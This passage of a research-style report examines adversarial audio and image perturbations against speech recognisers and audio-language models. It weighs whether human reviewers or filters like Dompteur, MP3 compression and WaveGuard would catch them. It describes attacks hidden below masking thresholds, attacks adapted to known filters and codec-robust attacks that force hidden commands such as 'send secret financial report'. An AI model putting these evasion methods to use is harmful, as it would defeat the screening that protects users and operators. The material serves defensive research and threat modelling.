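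| Attack | People's average rating | GPT-4o's average rating | Altered pictures GPT-4o rated as modified | TOPIQ's rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% | 0.46 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% | −0.06 |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% | 0.13 |
| DA | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% | 0.27 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% | 0.10 |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% | 0.14 |

GPT-4o also rated 96% of the clean pictures as real. It agreed with people about the obvious attacks but missed most of the AdvPP pictures, which people on average still thought were modified. So it could reject obvious attacks with little effort, but an attack that got past it might still have been noticed by people. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to compare them with people again.

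No image measure had a correlation above 0.46 with people's ratings for any attack. Part of the reason may be that few people rated each picture. NCF's pictures had fewer than two ratings each on average, so chance had a large effect on their scores. But AdvPP's pictures had about ten each, and their best correlation was only 0.10. The measures also compare each picture with its original, which the raters did not see, so a wall repainted in a plausible colour can count as a large change even though it may look natural.

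Other measures compare sets of pictures instead of individual ones. NCF ranked first when these measures were combined with TOPIQ, though people rated it lowest.

### Trained listeners and online panels

Participants in online studies use their own screens or headphones and are rarely specialists. SCOOTER's raters had a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. Raters' backgrounds can affect their answers in unexpected ways. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, found that people who had never heard of adversarial examples were more suspicious of pictures than people who had. This may be a difference in response bias rather than sensitivity.

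Sound engineers use a much stricter procedure for faint faults. ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), known as BS.1116, is still in force and allows results only from expert listeners, who train before the test. They hear the material in advance and discuss the faults in small groups. With this training, some people who start with little ability can become expert enough for the test.

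In each trial, the listener can switch freely between three clips, A, B and C. A is the original recording. B and C are the original and the processed version, in random order. The listener grades both against A, from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). Switching is almost instantaneous, because people remember the details of a sound only briefly. A session lasts no more than 20 to 30 minutes, followed by a break at least as long.

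Afterwards, the researchers check whether each listener graded the processed version lower than the hidden original more consistently than they would have by guessing. They can discard the results of anyone who did not. This is a problem when a change really is inaudible, because even the best listeners will be guessing.

BS.1116 deals with this by adding recordings with faults that experts are known to hear but non-experts are not. If all the listeners identify these faults but can't find any in the recordings under test, the ITU accepts the result as evidence that the processing is inaudible. If any listener misses them, the researchers must replace that listener and rerun the test. None of the adversarial audio studies in the previous section reported a check this demanding. Their checks used obvious differences, so passing them showed that people were paying attention but not that they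 could hear faint faults.

BS.1116 also requires researchers to search for the recordings most likely to reveal a fault. For adversarial audio, that would mean choosing speech with quiet pauses. But the standard excludes artificial signals designed to break the system under test, since broadcasters wouldn't normally transmit them. An audio coder can therefore pass even if an attacker could find mistakes in its masking model.

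ABX tests are simpler to run and give plain right or wrong answers. But they are poorly suited to proving equivalence, because the same accuracy implies a higher d′ than in a choice between two clips. Under the standard model, 55% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7 in an ABX test, compared with 0.18 in a two-clip choice. Showing that d′ is below 0.18 with ABX would take more than 100,000 answers.

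Online panels are good for disproving claims that nobody will notice a change. If ordinary people with ordinary equipment can see or hear it, as SCOOTER's raters could, there is no need to hire experts. If an online panel finds nothing, the result applies at most to people like those on the panel. A claim that nobody can tell the difference requires tests with trained listeners who have proved they can hear faults of a similar size.

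### When people hesitate

Some researchers count hesitation as a failure to notice. In *MIRROR*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied pictures made entirely by AI, which are not adversarial inputs but raise the same problem of definition. Fifty people judged whether pictures were real or generated. The generated pictures came from a collection of more than 30,000 made by 27 image generators. The researchers recorded how realistic each picture seemed, on a scale of 1 to 4, and how long people took to answer.

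They called a generated picture x "human-imperceptible" if it met either of two conditions:

S(x) ≥ τ or RT(x) > μ + σ

S is the realism score, τ is a chosen cut-off, RT is the response time, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of response times across the collection. A picture can therefore enter the set because people took unusually long to judge it, even if they correctly said it was generated.

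This is a reasonable way to collect difficult pictures for testing software, which was the set's purpose, but "human-imperceptible" is a misleading name for the set. People may hesitate because they have noticed something odd and are looking more closely. SCOOTER's raters slowed down on the AdvPP and ACA pictures, but on average they still judged the altered ones to be modified.

The set also depends on who took part. Over the whole collection, people without special training were right 76.9% of the time and computer vision experts 88.3%, so experts would probably recognise many pictures that other people get wrong. When researchers select pictures that one group found difficult, some get in by chance because a few people happened to be fooled or distracted. A new group would probably find those pictures easier, so researchers would need to test the selected pictures on new people before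 claiming that humans can't recognise them.

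## What can a reviewer at work be expected to catch?

People in listening tests judge a few dozen clips in one sitting, know what question they have to answer, and hear altered clips often. A reviewer who checks recordings sent to an AI system has none of these advantages. Altered clips are rare, the original is usually unavailable, a shift lasts for hours, and the reviewer may have other duties. No one knows what the next perturbation will sound like, either. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from studies of people checking radar screens, X-rays and synthetic voices, so it applies only partly to adversarial audio.

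### One altered clip in a thousand

Suppose a reviewer checks 100,000 clips, of which 100 are altered and 99,900 are clean, and hears noise as often as listeners in Qin and colleagues' study did, in 23% of masked clips and 19% of clean ones. The reviewer then flags 23 altered clips and about 18,981 clean ones. A flagged clip has a 0.12% chance of being altered, hardly more than the 0.1% chance for a clip picked at random. If a second check takes one minute per flagged clip, finding the 23 altered ones takes about 317 hours.

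If b is the share of clips that are altered, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is:

bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

A flag multiplies the odds of alteration by h/f, the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate. Here that ratio is only 1.2, and it could be 1, since the two percentages did not differ significantly. For half of the flags to be right, the ratio would have to be 999. A reviewer who catches 23% of altered clips would have to raise no more than one false alarm in about 4,300 clean clips.

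Even when perturbations are easy to hear, most of the reviewer's flags would be wrong. Listeners heard noise in 83% of the altered room-proof clips and 6% of the clean ones. At those rates, the reviewer would find 83 of the 100 altered clips but also flag about 6,000 clean ones, so only about one flag in 73 would be right.

The same listeners are far more useful after an incident. If investigators have ten suspect recordings and one is altered, and listeners flag 83% of altered recordings and 6% of unaltered ones, about 61% of their flags will be correct.

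Hiring more reviewers barely changes the odds. The table gives the results if three people independently check every clip at the rates of 23% and 19%.

| Who must flag the clip | Altered clips flagged, of 100 | Clean clips flagged, of 99,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 23 | 18,981 | 0.12% |
| Any of the three | 54 | 46,809 | 0.12% |
| At least two of the three | 13 | 9,449 | 0.14% |
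| All three | 1 | 685 | 0.18% |

If a flag from any one of the three reviewers counts, together they catch more than twice as many altered clips as one does, but false alarms increase by a slightly larger factor. Requiring all three to agree eliminates most of the false alarms, but also most of the correct detections. Real reviewers' judgments would also not be independent, because some clean clips sound noisy to everyone.

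### Why people miss rare targets

The calculation assumes that people at work flag clips as readily as people in a test, but they probably don't. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated baggage for targets. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This is called the low-prevalence effect.

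Professionals show this effect too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which newly trained airport screeners looked at five sets of X-rayed bags. Only the fourth set contained many weapons. The screeners did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists without telling them which cases were tests. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialists, where about 1% of cases were then positive. The specialists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half were positive, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

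False alarms were less common in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), but the difference was not significant. The formulas from the first section give a c of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to report a cancer when cancers were rare. Sensitivity may also have been lower in the clinic, with a d′ of 1.4 compared with 1.8. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but people in a real clinic would have noticed if half the cases were cancers.

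The smartphone game Airport Scanner provides data on rarer targets. Its players search X-rayed luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An altered clip in the example above is about as rare as the items in the second group. But the bags often contained other forbidden items, and players lose nothing important by missing one. The comparison may fit best when a reviewer has many kinds of problem to look for and adversarial audio is the rarest.

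*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, with an average shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the direction of the shift is not in doubt.

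In the example, a reviewer could become so reluctant to flag clips that they flag only 1% of the clean ones. At a d′ of 0.14, the hit rate falls to 1.4%. The reviewer now flags about 1,000 clean clips instead of 19,000, and finds one or two altered clips instead of 23. A manager who sees only the number of false alarms might mistake this for an improvement.

Part of the low-prevalence effect is specific to visual search. People who rarely find anything stop searching a picture sooner, whereas a recording plays to the end unless the listener stops it. The shift in criterion probably also occurs in listening, because early experiments with rare sounds found it too. Researchers also disagree about what causes the effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. Haste may explain some misses in quick computer tasks,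 but it seems unlikely to explain a miss in a radiologist's written recommendation.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they kept watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a pointer step around a clock-like dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. In later studies, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

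*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, notes that Mackworth found the decline with sounds as well as sights. Giving people a half-hour break, a telephone call or information about their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

People generally do better at monitoring sounds than at monitoring screens, and they keep it up for longer. One reason is that they can look away from a screen more easily than they can stop hearing a sound. When researchers made it impossible to look away, performance on visual tasks rose to about the level of listening tasks. Extra duties can make performance worse, though they didn't in every experiment. In one experiment, people who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal.

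Researchers still disagree about what declines. The National Research Council chapter attributes most of the loss to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, and limits losses of sensitivity to demanding tasks, such as those with weak signals, a fast pace or a load on memory. The 2025 review mentions a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while and report nothing during that time, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. Listening for a faint perturbation without the original for comparison involves both weak signals and memory, so a reviewer may well lose sensitivity too.

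Signals in these experiments were harder to catch than altered clips in a recording because they could not be replayed, so the results apply best to people who monitor live calls. But the signals were also easier to catch because they were much more frequent, at about 30 an hour in several classic studies. If clips last ten seconds and one in 1,000 is altered, a reviewer would hear an altered clip about every 2.8 hours.

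A half-hour session limit, like the one the ITU sets for expert listeners, is consistent with this evidence. It would slow the decline within a shift but would not address the effect of rarity.

### Listening for synthetic speech

Synthetic speech is a closer comparison, because the listener usually has a single clip and no original. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) recruited 529 people fluent in English or Mandarin, who heard sentences read by a woman or produced by software trained on her voice. In one version of the test, people heard 20 clips one at a time and said whether each was real or fake.

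Listeners recognised 73% of the fake clips but also called 32% of the real ones fake, which gives a d′ of 1.1. They gave much the same reasons, such as pauses and intonation, whether they were right or wrong. They knew that some of the clips were fake, though not how many, which may have made them suspicious of real voices.

The voices were already less advanced than the best of 2023, so people would probably find current ones harder to detect. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 2,215 people. Fabricated political speeches were harder to recognise when the voice came from a leading speech synthesiser than when it came from a voice actor. The share of speeches that were fabricated had no significant effect on how well people told them from real ones. This agrees with the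 finding that rarity changes the criterion more than the sensitivity.

Neither study gives a detection rate for altered audio. A synthetic voice has to imitate a person's rhythm, breathing and tone, and listeners notice errors in these. An altered clip adds something to the real voice, so it lacks those errors, though it may have hiss or roughness instead.

Mai and colleagues found that groups can outperform individuals. When they averaged people's confidence-weighted answers for each clip, a randomly chosen fake scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip about 96% of the time, compared with 74% for individual listeners. Averaging works better than counting flags because it uses weak suspicions as well as strong ones, and individual mistakes partly cancel out.

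For faint perturbations, however, the group would have to be very large. If listeners' errors are independent, averaging n ratings multiplies d′ by √n, so raising d′ from 0.14 to 3 would take about 460 listeners per clip. Even then, a criterion that flags one clean clip in 1,000 would catch only 46 of the 100 altered clips and would also flag 100 clean ones.

### Originals, replay and spectrograms

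Having the original for comparison helps. In the other version of their test, Mai and colleagues played the real and synthetic readings of the same sentence, and people picked the fake 86% of the time, compared with 70% overall accuracy for single clips. That increase exaggerates the benefit, because choosing between two clips is an easier task. A d′ of 1.1 would by itself produce about 78% correct with two clips. The remaining eight points suggest that hearing the readings side by side made small faults easier to recognise.

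A reviewer will rarely have the original of a phone call, but may be able to find the original of a song, an advertisement or a published speech and subtract it from the clip. Without the original, genuine recordings of the same speaker or phone line might help. In the image study by Liu and colleagues, untrained people recognised AI-generated pictures more accurately when they also saw real ones for reference.

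Replay has less support. Mai and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how often people played a clip and how often they were right. Replay may still help, because people probably replay the clips they find hardest. Spending longer on the whole test also made little difference.

Turning up the volume can help people detect weak sounds. In one experiment described in the National Research Council chapter, abruptly raising the level of a series of sound pulses halfway through a watch improved detection for the rest of it. With altered speech, amplification mainly helps in pauses, as the section on masking explained.

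Spectrograms should help in similar places. A reviewer may see but not hear a steady band of energy in a pause or at frequencies where speech has little energy. A perturbation below the masking threshold is harder to see because it lies close to stronger speech and adds little brightness there. A fair trial would give reviewers clean and altered clips and compare their d′ with and without spectrograms, since an odd-looking spectrogram could also cause false alarms.

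### Training and planted test clips

Training tends to help with what people practise. Mai and colleagues played five examples of synthetic speech to half of their participants before the test, which raised that group's confidence-weighted accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points. The Illinois News Bureau reports that sixteen young adults who practised finding knives in X-rayed bags got better at it, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of a different size. A reviewer trained to recognise the hiss of one attack may therefore be little better at catching another.

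Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after each trial whether they were right was associated with a larger shift towards answering "absent". When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers at work usually get no such feedback, even about the altered clips they miss, so their shift may be smaller than in many laboratory studies.

Feedback seems to work better when combined with extra targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only brief periods when targets were frequent and searchers got feedback improved detection, and these also raised false alarms.

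In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the work instead. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with a T and told people afterwards where it had been, people found more of the original Ts, without a significant rise in false alarms. A further experiment used two kinds of target, and people improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared more often in the added displays.

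Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

For audio, the planted clips would have to resemble the attacks that reviewers are likely to face. Reviewing them would also take time, since one display in six was planted in Becker and colleagues' experiment. But planted clips can also be used to measure performance, even if they don't improve it. An organisation that knows which clips it altered can count how many its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from ordinary work. It could also check whether performance drops during a shift. The planted clips would have to be rare for this purpose, as they were in the mammogram study, because common ones would make reviewers more alert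 than usual.

### Automatic screening

A detector can send reviewers only the doubtful clips, which reduces their work and makes altered clips less rare among those they see. Suppose 100 of 100,000 clips are altered, and the detector flags 90% of the altered clips and 10% of the clean ones. The reviewer would then receive 90 altered clips and 9,990 clean ones, so the share of altered clips would rise from 0.1% to 0.9%.

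If the reviewer then judges the flagged clips by ear, keeping 23% of the altered ones and 19% of the clean ones, 21 altered clips remain among about 1,900 clean ones. The reviewer has dismissed the other 69 altered clips that the detector found. With the room-proof clips, whose alterations are much easier to hear, the reviewer would keep 75 of the 90 altered clips, and 11% of all the clips kept would be altered. Human review after a screen therefore helps only if people can judge something the screen can't. Otherwise, adjusting the screen's threshold would be better.

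Detectors can be more accurate than people. Liu and colleagues' 2026 detector was right about 89.6% of pictures from 27 image generators, slightly more than computer vision experts. But when a detector screens inputs first, the reviewer never sees the ones it wrongly lets through. GPT-4o let through most of the altered pictures from one attack that people found suspicious. Mai and colleagues' 2023 detectors were perfect on voices like those in their training data, but those trained on other data tended to rate real clips as more suspicious than fakes. That result is old, but the altered singing described earlier still fooled detection software in 2026.

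### Judging meaning and context

If a perturbation is inaudible under the reviewer's listening conditions, d′ is zero. The reviewer then flags altered and unaltered recordings at the same rate, whatever criterion they use, so a flag doesn't change the odds that a recording was altered. Breaks, training, motivation and extra reviewers cannot change this. The reviewer needs a tool that changes the sound or shows something other than the sound.

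The machine's transcript is one such source of evidence. Listeners in the tests by Schönherr and colleagues and by Ettenhofer and colleagues understood altered speech about as well as clean speech, so a reviewer should usually be able to check the transcript against what the speaker said.

The comparison will still produce false alarms, because speech recognisers make mistakes on clean audio. In 2019, Qin and colleagues' recogniser got fewer than 5% of words wrong on clean audio, but only 59% of sentences entirely right. Newer recognisers should do better. A reviewer could ignore the occasional wrong word and flag only transcripts with a different meaning, which would separate most whole-sentence attacks from ordinary mistakes. An attack that changes one word, such as the amount of a payment, would be much harder to tell from an ordinary mistake.

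Some newer models answer spoken questions directly, without producing a transcript. The reviewer can then check whether the answer makes sense, but may not notice a plausible false answer without knowing the right one.

Context also provides evidence beyond the sound itself. Mai and colleagues cite studies in which people used their knowledge of politics to recognise faked videos of politicians. They also describe a call to a bank manager in Hong Kong in which a company director's cloned voice asked for transfers of $35 million. The manager sent $400,000 before realising that something was wrong. A reviewer who knows what a customer normally asks for could question an unusual order, however natural the recording sounds, but would have to see the order before the system carries it out.

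## Would it help to limit the machine to what people can hear?

Speech recognisers use sound that people cannot hear, and attackers can hide perturbations in it. If a recogniser discarded that sound, a perturbation would have to be audible to have any effect, so a reviewer might notice it. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, lists forcing attackers to add audible distortion as a possible aim of a defence, but warns that audible distortion is hard to measure.

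Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built a speech recogniser, *DOMPTEUR*, on this principle. They accept that adversarial inputs will always exist and try only to make them audible.

### How Dompteur filters a recording

Dompteur is a modified version of Kaldi, the recogniser that Schönherr and colleagues attacked in 2018. It calculates a masking threshold H from the clip it receives, for every time n and frequency k, and compares it with the level of the sound there, S. It then deletes the sound wherever:

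S(n,k) ≤ H(n,k) + Φ

At Φ = 0, the filter deletes only sounds that the masking model predicts are inaudible. At Φ = 12 dB, it also deletes sounds up to 12 dB above the threshold, many of which people can hear.

In the earlier example, a 70 dB tone at 1 kHz raises the threshold at 1.2 kHz to 43 dB, so if an attacker adds a 42 dB tone at 1.2 kHz, the filter removes it even at Φ = 0. But the filter uses the total level at each frequency and can't separate the perturbation from the original. If the attacker adds the 42 dB tone at 1 kHz instead, it changes the level of the 70 dB tone by at most a third of a decibel. People wouldn't hear that change, but the filter would keep it along with the tone. Dompteur therefore still lets through inaudible changes to audible sounds, so its limit is looser than "what people can hear".

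A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, where speech carries little information. Eisenhofer and colleagues then trained the recogniser from scratch on about 81 hours of filtered recordings of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

### The cost in accuracy

Unmodified Kaldi got 5.90% of words wrong on ordinary speech. Limiting the frequency range to 200–7,000 Hz lowered this to 5.55%, so the recogniser did not need frequencies outside that range. Adding the masking filter raised the error rate to 6.10% at Φ = 0 and to 7.83% at Φ = 14, the latter about a third higher than unmodified Kaldi's.

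Eisenhofer and colleagues had to retrain Kaldi, because filtering the speech raised the unmodified recogniser's error rate from 5.90% to 8.74%. They conclude that ordinary recognisers rely on sound that people can't hear. This probably explains part of the increase, but the filter also leaves gaps in the spectrum that weren't in Kaldi's training data, and these could cause errors too. After retraining, the error rate was almost the same for filtered speech (6.10%) and unfiltered speech (6.33%).

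### An attacker who knows about the filter

The 2018 attack, which hides its changes below the masking threshold, never succeeded against Dompteur. The researchers therefore tested an attacker who knew everything about the recogniser and its filters and could change the audio by any amount. The attacker tried to make the recogniser transcribe 50 clips, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report".

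They measured the noise by segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average of the ratios in decibels for each 16-millisecond segment. Pauses therefore count as much as loud vowels. In the earlier example of a vowel and a pause with a steady hiss, the ordinary ratio was 32 dB, but the segmental ratio would be 15 dB. The table gives averages for the successful attacks only.

| Recogniser | Successful attacks, of 50 | Segmental signal-to-noise ratio |
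|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, changes hidden by masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Kaldi, no hiding | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 2 | −13.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

The paper's headline result is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average, or about 270 times the power. The 24.33 dB is the difference between the first row (8.71 dB) and the row for Φ = 12 (−15.62 dB). The first row averages 37 successful attacks, and the Φ = 12 row averages two. An average of two clips is unreliable, as the lower noise at Φ = 13 suggests.

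The result for Φ = 6 is better supported. Nearly all the attacks still succeeded, but they needed 13.4 dB more noise than the masked attacks on Kaldi, and the perturbation had about three times the power of the speech. At Φ = 0, which corresponds to the limits of human hearing, every attack succeeded with only 5.3 dB more noise, so most of the benefit came from making the machine less sensitive than people.

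Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a Φ of at least 12, which raises the word error rate by at least 1.82 percentage points. No attack succeeded at Φ = 14, but they warn that attacks using other clips or new methods might still succeed. The tests measured only the noise these attacks added, and a better attack might need less.

Restricting the frequency range alone did not make attacks louder. With the masking filter switched off, the researchers tried six ranges, the narrowest being 500–3,000 Hz. The signal-to-noise ratio stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 dB in all six because the attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining frequencies. However, the two narrowest ranges reduced the number of successful attacks to 11 and 12 out of 20.

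The filter worked less well when the hidden command was in music. At Φ = 0, all 50 attacks succeeded, and they needed 3 dB less noise than attacks without hiding on unmodified Kaldi. At Φ = 12, three of 50 succeeded, and the music was still slightly stronger than the noise by the segmental measure. The researchers attribute the higher signal-to-noise ratios for music to its wide range of loudness, and say the altered music sounded about as distorted as the altered speech.

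### The listening test

The researchers recruited 355 people online for a MUSHRA test, in which listeners rate several versions of a recording against the original. The test used two recordings each of speech, music and birdsong. For each recording, people rated the hidden original, a masked attack on Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 0, 6 and 12, and a deliberately noisier version (the anchor).

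The version people heard accounted for 76.5% of the variation in their ratings. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that people can easily tell attacks on Dompteur from clean recordings. There is little doubt about this for Φ = 12, at least for speech, where the perturbation had about 36 times the power of the original. The 76.5% is weaker evidence for Φ = 0, because it covers all six versions together. The difference between ratings of the original and the anchor would alone produce much of it, even if people rated the Φ = 0 version much like the masked attack on Kaldi.

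### Does audible mean noticed?

Every listener in this test could play the original, but a reviewer usually can't. In Qin and colleagues' study, listeners were much better at recognising masked clips when they could compare them with the originals. The attacks in the Dompteur paper are much louder than those clips, so people would probably notice more of them. But in Yakura and Sakuma's survey, about half of the listeners heard nothing abnormal even in the clip with the strongest perturbation.

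A reviewer who hears the noise still has to decide what caused it. If one clip in 1,000 is altered and 5% of genuine recordings are just as noisy because of bad lines or traffic, only about 2% of the clips flagged for noise will be altered. This is true even if every perturbation is obvious. The reviewer would also add little to a program that measures noise, unless the altered clips sound different from ordinary noisy ones.

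A better test would intersperse altered clips among genuine recordings with equally loud background noise and play them one at a time. Researchers could then calculate d′ for each value of Φ. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not run such a test, so Dompteur is good evidence that a defence can make attacks louder but little evidence that reviewers would catch them.

They describe a more ambitious goal of forcing attackers to change the audio so much that a person hears the hidden sentence itself. A listener who hears "send secret financial report" is unlikely to dismiss it as a poor connection. Dompteur did not achieve this goal.

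### MP3 coding and other simple measures

MP3 compression also discards sound using a masking model, and it needs no new software. In 2018, Schönherr and colleagues briefly tested it on their altered clips. It disrupted the hidden sentence but did not restore the original one. Kaldi had not been trained on MP3 files, and the researchers predicted that such training would move the weakness into the audible range without removing it. The Dompteur results three years later largely support this prediction.

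Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues tested MP3 more thoroughly in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020). Their recogniser got 17.8% of characters wrong on clean speech and 62.2% on altered clips, most of which had audible noise. Heavy compression of the altered clips lowered the error rate only to 57.4%. A recogniser trained on equally compressed speech did little better, at 55.3%. MP3 also made ordinary noisy speech harder to recognise. With faint white noise, errors rose from 19.1% to 29.1%, though the recogniser in this test had been trained only on uncompressed speech.

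The attacks in that study were not designed to survive the compression. Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2018 that altered clips could survive MP3 compression if the perturbation was about 15 dB louder. So MP3 compression also pushes attackers towards louder changes.

*WaveGuard* compares the transcripts of an audio clip before and after processing, and flags the clip if they differ too much. With no defence, the largest change an attack had to make to any sample averaged 81. For an attacker who knew about the defence, that average was 92 when the processing was a simple frequency filter, and about 2,460 when *WaveGuard* rebuilt the sound from a mel spectrogram, whose frequency bands are spaced roughly as people hear pitch. A change of 2,460 is 7.5% of the largest possible sample value and very likely audible, judging by its size rather than by a listening test.

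Compression is still not a dependable defence for newer recognisers. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) found in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* that MP3 cut word errors from 38% to 20% for Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser, when the attacker ignored the compression. For another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, MP3 raised errors from 10% to 18%. Neural coders, which compress sound with a neural network, did better with both recognisers but lost much of this advantage when the attacker took full account of the coder.

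The record is similar for audio-language models, which answer questions about sound or respond to spoken requests. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that a neural coder stopped almost every attack, but warns that an informed attacker could adapt. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues reported attacks that succeeded 85.5% of the time after moderate compression with Opus, a format common in internet calls. Some also survived MP3 compression.

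### Perceptual filtering in current models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put a filter like Dompteur's in front of a current audio-language model. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) has a category of defences called guard filters, but these models screen requests for harmful content and don't remove inaudible sound.

*Revisiting Acoustic Features for Robust ASR* (Shah, 2024) continues the broader effort to make machines hear more as people do. It tested speech recognisers with spectrograms modelled on human hearing. One of these spectrograms imitates lateral suppression, in which a strong nerve response weakens neighbouring ones. This spectrogram made recognisers significantly more robust to adversarial inputs than the standard one did, with little loss of accuracy.

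The closest current work trains a model to withstand masked sound instead of filtering it out. In *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) trained a model that listens and speaks at the same time, using random noise shaped like the masking threshold and noise added to the model's internal representation of the sound. They then tested an attacker who knew about the defence and had to keep every change at or below the threshold. The attacker could force a chosen response 91.7% of the time before this training and 8.3% afterwards. When training left out the threshold-shaped noise, the attacker succeeded 14.9% of the time. Speech quality fell by 2.3%.

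This is encouraging for the idea behind Dompteur, because most changes that a masking model predicts to be inaudible stopped working, with only a small drawback. But Shamsaie and Modarressi tested no changes above the threshold, so their results don't show how loud an attack would now have to be. They also report no listening test. Like Qin and colleagues, they applied the threshold separately at each frequency, so some changes within the limit may have been audible.

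Dompteur's method would be harder to transfer. It requires retraining, which takes far more computation for a large model than for a recogniser trained on 81 hours of speech, although Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that adapting an existing model might take less. Many audio-language models also have to recognise music and everyday sounds, and a filter that keeps only the speech range would remove some of the audio they need.

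## How should a threat model describe the human observer?

Researchers who study adversarial inputs usually state what the attacker knows and can do, but seldom who might notice the result. Sen and colleagues point out that the usual reason for keeping changes small assumes an "inspector" who removes suspicious items before they reach the AI system. Misjudging what this inspector would notice leads researchers to set the wrong limit on changes. If the limit allows changes the inspector would spot, researchers will count attacks that would fail in practice, and if it excludes changes the inspector would miss, defenders will feel safe from attacks that would succeed.

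### What attackers are free to change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five classes according to what they may do to an input.

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker starts from an input they did not choose, and people must be unable to detect any change to it.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker starts from a given input but may change it in any way that keeps its content. The illegal boxing stream belongs here.
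- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may make any input that seems real to a person. Someone banned from a building, for example, needs a disguise that fools the face-recognition cameras without alerting the guards.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may make any input that delivers a particular payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may use anything at all, like a thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone.

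Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, and found none. A subtler change often helps, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone finds out. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can make a more obvious one or start from a different input. They argue that knocking over a stop sign would be easier than altering it to fool self-driving cars, an example researchers often use to justify small changes.

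Later papers support this view. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) notes that nothing restricts real attackers to imperceptible changes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews documented attacks, some of which, such as the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, relied on human effort alone.

The argument is weaker where a person watches the inputs. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were poor at detecting small changes to pictures but did far better when pixel values could change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The paper concludes that small changes are the greater risk for systems with human operators, who could spot the larger ones. But an operator who never sees the original may miss changes that would be easy to see beside it.

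### What small-change tests are good for

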